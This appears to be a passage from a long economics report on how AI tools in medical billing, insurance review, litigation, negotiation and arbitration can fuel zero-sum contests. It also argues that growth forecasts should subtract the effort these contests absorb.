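Even accurate billing codes can make care more expensive without improving it. If doctors used to record half of their complicated visits as simple ones, the prices insurers negotiated reflected that. Once doctors record every visit correctly, insurers pay more for the same care. But accurate records also help the next doctor and direct more money to clinics with sicker patients.

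### How insurers respond

According to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025), the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level in October 2025 unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. Insurers can also cut all their rates at the next negotiation. Dai and colleagues expect such measures to erode the gains from AI scribes, leaving late adopters worse off than if nobody had used them.

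Suppose ten practices each bill an insurer for 1,000 visits at an average of $100. Nine adopt a scribe that raises their bills by 5 per cent, and the insurer then cuts its rates until its total spending is back where it started:

| | Before | With scribes | After the rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each practice with a scribe | $100,000 | $105,000 | $100,478 |
| The practice without one | $100,000 | $100,000 | $95,694 |
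| Insurer's total | $1,000,000 | $1,045,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the scribe costs $2,000 a year, the nine adopters end up with $98,478 each, which is less than before but more than they would have without it. Their doctors also keep any time it saves. The practice without a scribe loses $4,306 although it did nothing differently. PHTI warns that practices in this position tend to be small, rural or independent.

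Insurers may also pass the cost on. The consulting firm PwC expects medical costs in employer plans to rise by 9 per cent in 2027 and names providers' AI tools as one of the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). TechTarget reports that about 70 per cent of health plans ranked such tools among their top three sources of cost growth, but this is the opinion of one side in the dispute.

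Insurers can benefit from more diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers more for sicker members. An AI scribe that records more illnesses can therefore raise an insurer's income at taxpayers' expense. The government already lowers its payments to offset this, and Dai and colleagues expect larger reductions if AI speeds up the trend.

### Denials and appeals written by software

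*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37 per cent used AI for prior authorization and 44 per cent for deciding claims. Providers use it to write requests and appeals. Some of PHTI's participants described "bot wars", in which insurers' and providers' programs exchange more and more messages about the same request. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included.

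Cheaper review could also lead insurers to require prior authorization for more treatments. Traditional Medicare, which historically has not required it, is now testing AI-assisted reviews of selected services in six states.

There is little evidence on whether AI has changed denial rates. Patients have sued insurers over denials by algorithms, and those cases are still in court. At UCSF, AI scribes did not change the share of claims insurers denied. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, a tool that checks prescription requests in advance cut denials for missing information by 68 per cent and appeals by 88 per cent, but those figures come from Optum, the company that runs it.

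No one seems to have compared how often AI-written and human-written appeals succeed. Even good figures could mislead, because the success rate can fall while more patients get treatment approved. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only about 12 per cent of prior authorization denials, and insurers reverse 82 per cent of those. For every 1,000 denials, that means about 120 appeals and 98 reversals. Suppose AI raises the number of appeals to 500, and half of the additional ones succeed. The reversal rate falls to 58 per cent, but 288 patients get their treatment approved instead of 98. If the 190 additional reversals correct mistakes, the extra appeals are worth having. An insurer that expected to lose so many appeals would also have more reason to decide correctly the first time.

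### Rules that limit the race

Several states now forbid insurers from letting AI alone deny care. Illinois, for example, requires a "clinical peer" to make any denial based on medical necessity, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Under such a rule, each denial still takes a person's time, which limits denials much as the time it took to write a letter once limited complaints. But Mello and colleagues worry that a reviewer who sees an AI's summary first may simply agree with it. The state rules probably don't apply to employers that insure their own workers, and those employers cover most people who get insurance through a job. The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, and it isn't clear whether these rules would survive.

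Federal rules require Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and some other plans to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days. These deadlines stop insurers from delaying until patients give up, but they also give insurers another reason to automate. None of these sources reports a measured effect of the deadlines or the state laws on denials or costs.

These rules restrain only the insurers. Missouri and Indiana have also considered bills to restrict automatic reductions in billing levels, which would weaken insurers' main defence against inflated codes while leaving providers free to use AI to bill more. Dai and colleagues suggest checks on both sides, including public criteria for lowering a claim and random audits that compare a visit's recording with the signed notes. Some scribes don't keep the recording, as GAO points out, and those visits would be difficult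 to audit.

PHTI's participants generally favoured changing prices instead. One proposal would adjust payments for level 4 and 5 visits only at practices whose billing suddenly rises. This would reduce the incentive to buy a scribe to raise bills, and it would spare the small practice in the example. But it could also penalise a clinic that had just taken on sicker patients. The insurer would therefore need to check why billing had risen, and the clinic would have good reason to dispute the adjustment.

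## Could AI settle disputes more cheaply instead?

Hospitals and insurers will argue over bills for as long as both are in business, but most people with a dispute would rather end it. AI could help them end it early by showing both sides what a court would probably decide, bargaining for them, or deciding the case itself for less than a trial costs.

### When does a case go to trial?

Two sides who agree on what a court would award can settle for that amount and save the legal fees. In the standard model of settlement, they go to trial only if their estimates of the award differ by more than the trial would cost them in total.

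Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $25,000. The plaintiff expects to win with a probability of 0.7, so the claim is worth $70,000 to the plaintiff before costs. The defendant puts the probability at 0.4 and expects to lose $40,000. The plaintiff will accept anything above $45,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $65,000, which leaves room for a deal. In general, a case goes to trial when

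(p₁ − p₂) × J > C₁ + C₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, J is the award, and C₁ and C₂ are what a trial would cost each of them.

| | Gap in expected awards | Joint costs | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 | $65,000 | Settlement |
| AI makes trials cheaper | $30,000 | $10,000 | $65,000 | $45,000 | Trial |
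| AI forecasts also narrow the gap | $5,000 | $10,000 | $52,500 | $57,500 | Settlement |

Cheaper lawyering therefore makes trials more likely, even as better forecasts help the parties settle. If AI cuts the cost of a trial by 80 per cent, it must also cut the parties' disagreement about the likely outcome by 80 per cent to keep trials from becoming more common.

Imagine 1,000 disputes in which the gap ranges evenly from zero to $60,000. With joint costs of $50,000, 167 of them go to trial and the parties spend $8.3 million. With joint costs of $10,000, 833 go to trial and the parties again spend $8.3 million, while the courts hold five times as many trials. (The two totals match only because of the numbers in the example.)

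Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease*, expects cheaper legal work to make both sides tougher negotiators and to make trials, which have become rare in America, more common. One benefit is that defendants would have less reason to pay off baseless claims. Paying a nuisance claimant $20,000 to go away makes sense if a defence costs $25,000, but not if it costs $5,000.

All this assumes that trials become cheaper. In the simple contest model they don't, so both sides have as much reason to settle as before. Rules that preserve the saving, such as page limits, could therefore lead to more trials.

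### Giving both sides the same forecast

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can forecast a lawsuit's outcome from the court papers alone. They collected 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. A language model summarised each filing, and the forecasting software looked up how the most similar earlier cases had ended, then estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. Lera and colleagues trained the forecasting software on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the rest.

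The forecasts were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing a settlement. When the software put the chance of a win or a loss above 90 per cent, it was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time, but only about one filing in twenty produced such a forecast. Business and intellectual property disputes were among the hardest to forecast, as were cases involving companies. These are often the cases in which both sides can afford an arms race. Adding more detail about the facts, the judge and the lawyers did little to improve forecasts for the hardest cases, and forecasts didn't become more certain as a case went on.

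An uncertain forecast can still lead to a settlement. If both sides believe software that gives the plaintiff a 55 per cent chance of winning $100,000, they both value the claim at $55,000 and can save the cost of a trial by settling. Getting them to believe the same forecast is difficult, because each side could buy several and show the other only the most favourable one.

Working with a labour court in Mexico City, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) tried giving the parties a neutral forecast. Their paper, *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, studied workers who said their employers had dismissed them without the severance pay they were owed. In the first round of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79 per cent on average. Employers' lawyers put their own chance at 68 per cent, which left the workers a 32 per cent chance. Even if the two sides agreed on the size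 of the award, the amounts they expected the worker to receive therefore differed by 47 per cent of it. A statistical model based on past cases gave the workers a 41 per cent chance.

In a random half of the cases, staff gave whoever came to the hearing a sheet with the forecast and explained it for about five minutes. About 11 per cent of these cases settled that day, compared with 6 per cent of the others. When the worker was there, the sheet raised the settlement rate from 19 per cent to about 34 per cent. When only the worker's lawyer came, it had no clear effect, even three and a half years later. The lawyers apparently didn't pass the forecast on to their clients.

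Private lawyers at this court typically charge about $100 to file a case and take 30 per cent of what the worker recovers, so they can gain from filing even a weak claim. In a later round, when dismissed workers saw a forecast before hiring a lawyer, the share who settled within two months without suing rose from 39 to about 45 per cent.

Sadka and colleagues found that the forecasts left the typical worker better off. This is strong evidence that forecasts can end disputes early, at least when they reach the person who has to decide. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because only about 55 per cent of this court's cases normally settle, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of similar cases in richer countries.

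### Agents that negotiate

AI could also do the bargaining. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents will lower the cost of making deals. Suppose two neighbours would gain $300 between them by sharing a driveway, but agreeing on terms would take each of them three hours. If they value their time at $60 an hour, the talks cost $360 and they won't bother. If their agents can agree in a minute, the neighbours keep almost all of the $300, so the agents have created value rather than helped one neighbour beat the other. But Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion. If offers take no effort to make, people will receive far more of them, much as employers on Freelancer.com received more applications.

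In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), entrants in a competition wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other. Warmth was important to success. Dominant agents claimed more for their own side in the deals they reached, but dominance did not significantly affect the other outcomes. If everyone asked for a dominant agent, we would expect this advantage to cancel out when two agents divide a fixed sum.

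AI agents may also negotiate more calmly than people do. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep a warm tone when the other side is hostile, and can start its next negotiation unaffected by the last one. That could help a divorcing couple who can no longer discuss money without fighting.

Even a perfect negotiator can't always avoid a trial, because one side may know something the other doesn't. Suppose half the defendants have a 70% chance of losing a $100,000 case and the other half have a 40% chance. Each defendant knows which group they are in, but the plaintiff doesn't, and can make only one take-it-or-leave-it demand.

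If a trial costs each side $25,000, the plaintiff's best demand is $65,000, which every defendant will pay. If a trial costs each side $5,000, the best demand rises to $75,000. Defendants with weak cases pay it, the others refuse, and half of the disputes go to trial. The plaintiff's agent can't find out by asking whether a defendant's case is weak, since a defendant with a weak case has good reason to claim a strong one. Better document search might help more, because it could show the plaintiff how strong the defendant's case is.

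### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), a nonprofit that has run arbitrations since 1926, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It handles only two-party cases without live witnesses, and both parties have to opt in.

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the parties submit their claims and evidence, and the AI produces a summary for them to check. It then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. AAA-ICDR trained the AI on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases, and reports that in early tests it cut time by 20 to 25 per cent and costs by at least 35 per cent.

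AAA-ICDR projects that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. That is a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the reduction in the tests. All these figures come from AAA-ICDR, which sells the service, and its launch announcement gave no prices or number of cases.

Human review protects the parties but limits how much money AI can save. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI. Arbitrators who want their awards to stand therefore have reason to review the documents themselves.

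A cheaper arbitrator also doesn't stop the parties from spending money to win. In the earlier $100,000 lawsuit, a free AI judge would save the court's $25,000 but not the $50,000 the two sides spend. Deciding a case on documents alone may save the parties more, because neither side has to prepare witnesses.

An AI judge might make some kinds of effort pointless, such as appeals to sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the case file made the defendant sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and some included a precedent that favoured the defendant. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, much as law students had done. Posner and Saran leave open whether this makes GPT-4o a better judge, since few people would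 want students to decide such cases.

If making a client likeable no longer helps, both sides can stop paying for it. They may also disagree less about the likely result if they can first test their case on the program that will decide it. But they could use the program to test every draft of their arguments, and the side that tested more might gain an advantage.

### Changing the courts

Curl and colleagues discuss ways to make ordinary courts less adversarial. Federal judges can already appoint a neutral expert whom both parties pay. If each side would have spent $40,000 on its own expert, sharing one at that price saves them $40,000 in total, unless they hire more experts to attack the neutral one's report. Judges can also appoint a special master, a neutral person who could settle arguments about AI document review before they lead to rounds of motions. Congress could require such appointments.

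They also see advantages in AI arbitration as a voluntary alternative to court. It would take some pressure off judges, and researchers could compare human and AI decisions on speed, cost and the parties' satisfaction.

Hiring more judges is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. Curl and colleagues cite Arbel's calculation that moving all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid into the $9.4 billion federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 per cent, when it would probably need to double. They suggest that taxes on legal services, or on investors who fund lawsuits, could pay for more judges.

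Abramowicz wants judges to say when a legal rule depends on the cost of litigation, so that later judges can relax it if costs fall. In 2007 and 2009, for example, the Supreme Court made it easier to dismiss lawsuits at the start. Many commentators thought it wanted to reduce frivolous litigation, but the majority didn't give rising costs as the reason.

Cheaper enforcement can also make a law harsher than legislators intended. Suppose they set a $10,000 penalty for copying a photograph because they expect owners to sue only one offender in ten. The average offender then pays $1,000. If AI lets owners sue half the offenders, the average rises to $5,000. Abramowicz has a similar concern about prison sentences, which are sometimes long on paper so that prosecutors can obtain guilty pleas. Prosecutors who can handle more cases may be able to insist on longer terms.

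The two works disagree about when courts should borrow from systems in which the judge leads the investigation. Curl and colleagues see this as a way to restrain an arms race that cheap drafting could worsen. Abramowicz thinks the argument for it is strongest if legal work stays expensive. Which view fits better depends largely on whether AI lowers the cost of a whole case or only the cost of each page.

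### The right to a human judge

Curl and colleagues oppose replacing human judges entirely. The Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts, and an AI judge could make up facts or come under private influence. They also find the moral objections persuasive. Abramowicz cites Aziz Huq, who argues for a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. Replacing a human judge with a machine is easier to accept in a dispute over an unpaid $3,000 invoice than in a child custody case.

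Genuine consent would answer part of the objection. But companies often put arbitration clauses in contracts that customers and employees can't negotiate, and they could do the same with AI arbitration.

A cheap forum would also attract new disputes. If each case costs 35 per cent less, a 54 per cent rise in cases cancels the saving. According to Curl and colleagues, American debt collection suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made it easier to buy old debts and sue over them. Some courts responded by handing cases to assistants.

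But the threat of a cheap claim can also prevent disputes, for example by leading employers to pay the wages they owe. Suppose a builder underpays each of 100 subcontractors by $2,000, knowing that a claim would cost each of them $3,000. If a claim costs only $500, all 100 have reason to bring one, so the builder does better to pay in full from the start. To judge a low-cost forum for these claims, researchers would need to know how often builders pay what they owe, as well as how many cases the forum decides.

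## What should forecasts of AI's economic benefit subtract?

AI can save time on a lawsuit without making anyone richer, because the two sides may use the saved time to do extra work on the case. Forecasts for the whole economy usually ignore this and count every saving as a gain.

### The usual sum

Suppose an economy spends $100 a year, $20 of it on tasks that AI can help with, and AI makes those tasks 25 per cent cheaper. The same work now costs $15. People can spend the other $5 on something else, so the economy is about 5 per cent better off.

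Economists justify this kind of multiplication with Hulten's theorem, published in 1978. When an industry becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the improvement multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. A 10 per cent improvement in an industry with sales worth 3 per cent of GDP adds 0.3 per cent to total output, however many other industries depend on it. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of the theorem to tasks, so the gain depends on the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks.

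The theorem is exact only for small changes. It also assumes that prices reflect what things are worth to society. That's roughly true of bread, since someone who pays $3 for a loaf expects at least $3 of benefit from it and nobody else goes hungry as a result. But an heir might pay $5,000 for a legal brief that raises their expected share of an estate by $6,000, all of which comes from the other heirs. The price then reflects what the brief is worth to the heir who bought it, even though the brief may be worth nothing to society.

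Experiments that measure AI's time savings usually don't include an opponent. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a trial in which law students completed assignments 50 to 130 per cent faster with AI. The trial is good evidence about how quickly a lawyer can produce a document, but nobody with the same tool was writing against the students, so it is not good evidence about how many documents each side will produce in a lawsuit.

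### The corrected sum

Now suppose that a quarter of the affected tasks, $5 worth, are contests with an absorbed share of 1. The saving on those tasks is $1.25, and the contestants spend all of it on more briefs, advertisements or applications. The other $15 worth of tasks still yields $3.75, so the gain is 3.75 per cent instead of 5. In general,

gain = affected share × saving × (1 − contested part × absorbed share)

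where the contested part is the fraction of the affected tasks that are contests. The table keeps the affected share at 20 per cent and the saving at 25 per cent.

| Contested part | Absorbed share 0.5 | Absorbed share 1 | Absorbed share 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75% | 4.50% | 4.25% |
| 25% | 4.38% | 3.75% | 3.13% |
| 50% | 3.75% | 2.50% | 1.25% |

The last column is plausible. The rough figure for job applications on Freelancer.com was 3.2, because applicants spent far more extra time than the tool could have saved them. If a quarter of all affected tasks were like that, the gain would be only 1 per cent.

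A forecaster should subtract only the savings that contestants spend on competing harder, since contestants who keep a saving, for example because of a limit on effort, are richer. The subtraction should be smaller still if the extra effort also benefits outsiders. If each extra dollar of effort gives outsiders 50 cents' worth of benefit, the 1.25-point subtraction falls by half.

The cost of reading works in the other direction. In the earlier $100,000 lawsuit, the court's bill was 5 per cent of what the parties spent. A 25 per cent fall in the price of effort leads them to buy a third more of it, and if all contests are like that lawsuit, the extra reading costs about 0.08 per cent of output. The gain falls only from 3.75 to 3.67 per cent. But if reading submissions costs as much as writing them, a third more of them costs another 1.67 per cent of output, and the gain falls to about 2.1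 per cent. (Both figures assume that readers get no help from AI.)

Some of the people whose work AI replaces may also take jobs in contests, like the farmers who became criminals and police. In this example, using AI in the uncontested tasks frees resources worth 3.75 per cent of output. If a tenth of those resources goes into contests that produce nothing, the gain shrinks by another 0.38 percentage points.

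The more AI saves on productive tasks, the larger the share of remaining spending that goes to contests. Suppose AI makes the $20 worth of tasks 90 per cent cheaper. The $15 spent on productive tasks falls to $1.50, while the contestants still spend $5. Contests then account for 77 per cent of spending on these tasks, up from 25 per cent, although the economy is 13.5 per cent better off. Turner thinks a similar shift is almost certain in the long run, with zero-sum work taking up an ever larger proportion of economic activity.

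### Divorce lawyers and company lawyers

GDP measures the value of final goods and services. It includes the bread a family buys but doesn't count the baker's flour separately, because the price of the bread already covers it. Turner points out that this convention has an odd effect on contests. A divorce lawyer's fee is part of GDP because a household pays it, but a company's legal bill isn't counted separately because it is an input, like flour.

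Suppose the $100,000 lawsuit is between a divorcing couple. Before AI, they spend $50,000 on 250 hours of legal work. With AI, they spend the same amount on 2,500 hours. If statisticians adjust for the fall in the hourly price, they value the new hours at the old rate of $200, for a total of $500,000. Real GDP rises by $450,000, but the couple is no better off. If the statisticians instead track the price of a whole divorce, they record no change.

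If two companies each spend an extra $50,000 on lawyers, the lawyers' incomes rise by $100,000 and the companies' profits fall by $100,000, so total GDP stays the same. If the companies instead raise their prices to cover the bill, the increase is inflation, as Turner explains, and real GDP still doesn't rise.

When companies spend what AI saves them on competing with each other, the extra GDP never appears and the growth forecast is too high. This applies to most advertising, corporate litigation and computer security, because companies pay for them. When households spend their savings this way, GDP may grow as predicted or even faster, but welfare doesn't.

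Some contests hardly show up in GDP because the time people spend on them is unpaid. Examples are the extra half hour or so that applicants spent on each Freelancer.com job and the evening a resident spends on a complaint to the council. If AI saves people that evening, they are better off, but GDP doesn't change.

### How large is the contested part?

No national statistic separates contests from other work. Published estimates measure related things and range from about 1 per cent of the economy to nearly half.

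The largest estimate comes from Wallis and North (1986), who measured how much of the economy goes into making exchanges rather than making things in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*. For a house buyer, these transaction costs include legal fees and the time spent looking at other houses, but not the money that goes to the seller. Wallis and North counted everything that trade, finance, insurance and real estate used. In other industries, they added the wages of managers, supervisors, clerks, and purchasing and marketing staff. The total rose from about 25 per cent of national product in 1870 to about 45 per cent in 1970.

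Most of that is not contest effort. It includes the work of shop assistants who help customers buy shoes and payroll clerks who make sure that people get paid. Wallis and North also had trouble deciding where protection belongs. They imagined a castaway who locks a hut to keep out a clever monkey. They asked whether the lock is a transaction cost, since it protects property but involves no exchange, and whether the answer changes if the hut is in Manhattan and the intruder is a man. They admitted that they didn't know, but included police and guards anyway.

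In *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?* (Wallis and North, 1988), they asked what would happen to the growth figures if economists treated all this as a cost:

| What to subtract | American growth per year, 1870–1970 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.50% |
| The whole transaction sector | 3.18% |
| Only the part that counts as final output | 3.43% |
| The same, but leaving trade in | 3.47% |

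Subtracting the whole sector would be a mistake, because national product already excludes most of it as inputs. Trade stays in national product because getting goods to consumers is a final service. Subtracting the remainder would have lowered national product in 1970 by about 5 per cent.

Wallis and North conclude that transaction costs are not waste, since profit-seeking companies choose to pay most of them. This is a good argument that the spending benefits the companies, but it doesn't show that society gains, because Tullock's would-be monopolist also had good reason to spend $99 on driving out rivals.

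Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev instead count the people who do "guard labour", meaning work that protects property and enforces rules. By their broadest count in one article, 5.2 million Americans, between 3 and 4 per cent of the labour force, worked as guards, served in the armed forces or made weapons in 2011. Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people* objects that their figures for guards use an official category that also includes firefighters and animal-control officers. Private security guards make up only about a third of that category.

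Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, get a far higher number by using a definition that includes occupations devoted to "labor extraction", meaning getting work out of employees. They find that the share of the labour force in such jobs rose from 19.5 per cent in 1950 to 29.4 per cent in 2017. But a supervisor may both check that nobody is slacking and work out how to finish a job sooner, and only the checking resembles a contest.

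Job counts also leave out contests between machines. In 2018 Turner cited an estimate that Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete for new coins, used 30 terawatt hours of electricity a year, as much as Morocco. An AI arms race could likewise use a lot of computing power without employing many people.

### What a profession adds or takes away

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, come closer to the right question. They ask how much each profession benefits or harms everyone else, beyond what its members earn, and take their answers from earlier research. 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), from a charity that gives careers advice, lists a later version of the estimates:

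| Profession | Effect on others per job | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research | +$950,440 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research brings |
| Teaching | +$130,706 | Pupils' later earnings, minus teachers' pay |
| Engineering and programming | +$18,720 | Comparison of countries with more and fewer engineers |
| Law | −$31,200 | Comparison of countries with more and fewer lawyers |
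| Management | −$64,800 | A model of chief executives' pay |
| Finance | −$104,000 | An estimate of rent-seeking in the industry |

If we apply the figure for law to America's roughly 1.3 million lawyers, the harm comes to about $41 billion a year, a small fraction of 1 per cent of GDP. The 2015 paper cites an estimate that rent-seeking in finance makes up 1.4 per cent of GDP.

The figure for lawyers is weak. It comes from a 1991 comparison of countries, and countries with many lawyers may also differ in their politics, laws or history. Lockwood and colleagues call the estimates highly uncertain. They also assume that all work in a profession has the same effect on others, so they treat drafting a will as just as harmful as litigating one. And we can't use an average for existing jobs to predict what happens when every lawyer does more work per case.

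Industry sales are more up to date, but they don't measure contests either. Worldwide advertising revenue, projected at $814 billion in 2025, is less than 1 per cent of world output, and some of it pays for useful information and television programmes. E-discovery sales are only about $20 billion. Administrative complexity in American health care wastes an estimated $266 billion, about 0.8 per cent of current US GDP, but much of that has nothing to do with disputes. On the other hand, sales figures leave out the lawyers, negotiators and security staff whom companies employ directly.

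Forecasters need to know how much AI affects contests compared with other work, as well as what share of the economy contests make up. Suppose contests make up 5 per cent of the economy, AI affects 20 per cent of all tasks, and the forecast gain is 5 per cent. If AI affects contests no more than other work, they make up 5 per cent of the affected tasks, and the gain falls by 0.25 percentage points. If AI affects every contest, they make up 25 per cent, and the gain falls by 1.25 points. The 25 per cent share is a high figure that is hard to rule out rather than an estimate. The true share is probably between the two, since AI is especially good at writing, searching and arguing, but people also use it for programming, teaching and book-keeping.

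### When GDP rises and welfare falls

A corrected forecast counts a wasted saving as zero benefit. Acemoglu also considers a worse case, in which AI may create new products that harm their users, such as software that manipulates consumers. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, he calculates that revenue from such "manipulative" tasks might raise GDP by 2 per cent while lowering welfare by 0.72 per cent. Each dollar of revenue would then come with a net welfare loss of 36 cents, and GDP would overstate the change in welfare by 2.72 percentage points.

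The calculation relies on studies of social media. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that no evidence shows that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh good ones. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint. It also doubts that people are trapped into using AI because everyone else does, and suggests that they use image generators such as Midjourney for fun.

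These objections are fair, and the 0.72 per cent is best read as an illustration. Acemoglu left the harmful tasks out of the main forecast anyway. But the objections barely weaken the case for subtracting contests, which doesn't require any harmful new products. People can enjoy making pictures with AI and still find that their job applications no longer stand out. The chatbot in the e-book experiment made the contest between publishers more decisive without selling readers worse books.

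### Do the growth forecasts make a correction?

Acemoglu's main forecast, first published in 2024, is that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it) by less than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The forecast is low partly because Acemoglu expected AI to struggle with tasks that require judgement and have no clear right answer. AI has become much more capable since then, so it could affect a far larger share of tasks and save far more on each than he assumed.

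Fruits and Stout review several other forecasts. In 2025, Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters estimated for the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI could affect about 10 per cent of American GDP in the short run and 15 per cent over two decades. They assumed labour-cost savings of about 25 per cent at first, perhaps rising to 40 per cent. Multiplying the GDP shares by these savings gives gains of 2.5 and 6 per cent, though the actual gains would be lower because the savings apply only to labour. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani forecast a rise of 7 per cent in annual world GDP over ten years. Erkan Erdem and Dileep Birur forecast in 2025 that rapid adoption could add $2.48 trillion to American GDP by 2030.

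The next table shows what would happen to three of these forecasts if contests absorbed a quarter of the gain.

| Forecast | Original gain | After losing a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, productivity over 10 years | under 0.66% | under 0.50% |
| Briggs and Kodnani, world GDP over 10 years | 7% | 5.25% |
| Erdem and Birur, US GDP by 2030 | $2.48 trillion | $1.86 trillion |

Fruits and Stout describe no deduction for contests in any of the forecasts. They do see the problem, since they say the Penn Wharton results depend on whether lower costs lead to more output or to "rent reallocation", where money just changes hands. This distinction is close to the one between production and contests, but it leaves out the worst case, in which the contestants use up the money.

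The correction is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. Briggs and Kodnani's figure is more than ten times Acemoglu's, though the two don't measure quite the same thing, and losing half of it to contests would still leave it more than five times as large. A rough estimate of how much AI will add to growth therefore depends more on how many tasks it can do and how soon companies will use it. But leaving out contests makes every forecast too optimistic about the savings it counts, whereas other errors may make one forecast too high and another too low.

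### What the productivity figures show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts average labour productivity growth at 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 per cent since. If AI caused all of the half-point difference from the recent average, and the improvement lasted for ten years, it would add about 5 per cent to output.

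Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. When they did most of their analysis, in June 2026, most companies were using AI lightly or not at all.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". This view is based on the productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend time and money on training staff and reorganising their work. That produces little that statisticians can measure, and productivity may even fall before the gains come.

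GDP growth has been strong, but it is an even poorer guide to what AI saves, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether its computers are later used to discover drugs or to write legal motions. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, by the first official estimate. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent.

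In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the construction boom has added to American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which don't count toward GDP. He therefore estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if the effect of higher share prices on consumer spending is included.

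Furman's simulation deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks these gains are probably beginning, but that the signs are "debatable and not large". The 0.3 per cent therefore does not measure how useful AI is, and comparing it with the 5 per cent in the corrected sum would be a mistake.

None of these figures measures how much contests absorb, because slow adoption, the early part of a J-curve, wasted savings and unmeasured benefits would all produce the same modest number. Turner argues that zero-sum activity helps explain why productivity growth has been disappointing despite rapid progress in computing. That could be true, but the evidence would have to come from what companies and households do with their savings, not from the national total.

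### What forecasts should add

Gains in science and medicine could be much larger than any losses from contests. Lockwood and colleagues cite Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel's estimate that medical research brings others benefits worth more than 15 per cent of GDP. That is over ten times the 1.4 per cent they cite for rent-seeking in finance. If AI made medical research a twelfth more valuable, the gain would be about 1.25 per cent of GDP, enough to offset the loss in the main example.

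The estimate depends heavily on how much one thinks an extra year of life is worth, and AI-designed drugs still have to go through trials. Scientists also compete for grants and places in journals, so some of the savings in research will go into longer applications. Even if the estimate were five times too high, the gain from medical research would outweigh the finance figure, but it would not reduce losses elsewhere, such as those from needlessly expensive lawsuits.

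Many of these benefits will be hard to find in GDP. A Gulf Times column that makes Turner's argument gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which should speed up drug discovery. When a drug's patent expires, its price falls toward the cost of making it. If a million patients take a drug that costs $1,000 a year and the price drops to $20, spending on it falls from $1 billion to $20 million a year, while the patients are just as healthy and each have $980 more a year. In Turner's extreme case, a nearly free pill that let everyone live in good health to 100 would add almost nothing to GDP at current prices.

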